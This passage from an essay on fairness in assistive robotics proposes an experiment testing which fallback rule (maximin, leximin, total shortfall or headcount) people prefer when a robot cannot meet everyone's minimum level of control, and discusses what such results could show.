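No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose among fallback rules when several control floors can't all be met. Existing experiments used income, drinks and harvests, and people may feel differently about losing their only choice than about losing a dollar. The students could also usually expect to get the floor they voted for.

A suitable experiment needs options that separate the rules. Suppose four people each have a floor of 4 bits, and the robot can produce the following levels of control:

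| Option | Control in bits | Floors met | Total shortfall | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 8 | Maximin (tied with B) |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 6 | Leximin, maximin (tied with A) |
| C | 1, 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 5 | Total shortfall |
| D | 4, 1, 4, 0 | 2 | 7 | Headcount |

Each person reaches 4 bits under at least one option, but no option gives all four people 4 bits. Preferring A to B would support levelling down. Choosing B over C and D would support leximin's choice, but testing whether people give the worst off absolute priority would require a few more menus with larger gains and losses.

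So that participants don't have to think in bits, the experimenters could let them spend an hour in a building with 4 activities to choose from and another hour in one with 16. Some would choose as outsiders, some behind a veil of ignorance, and some knowing their position. The experimenters should also vary how useful control below the floor is, since this could decide between B and D. They should describe the options both in words and with neutral labels, because the wording seemed to matter a lot in the harvesting game.

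Even a large majority for one rule wouldn't prove it right. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think agreement among impartial people has some moral authority, while Weidinger and colleagues say only that such evidence can inform the debate. If most participants chose D, one person would still have no control, and could reasonably ask why other people's willingness to risk being in that position should count against them. The results would be more useful if the participants included people who, like Ines and Omar, already depend on someone else to leave a room.
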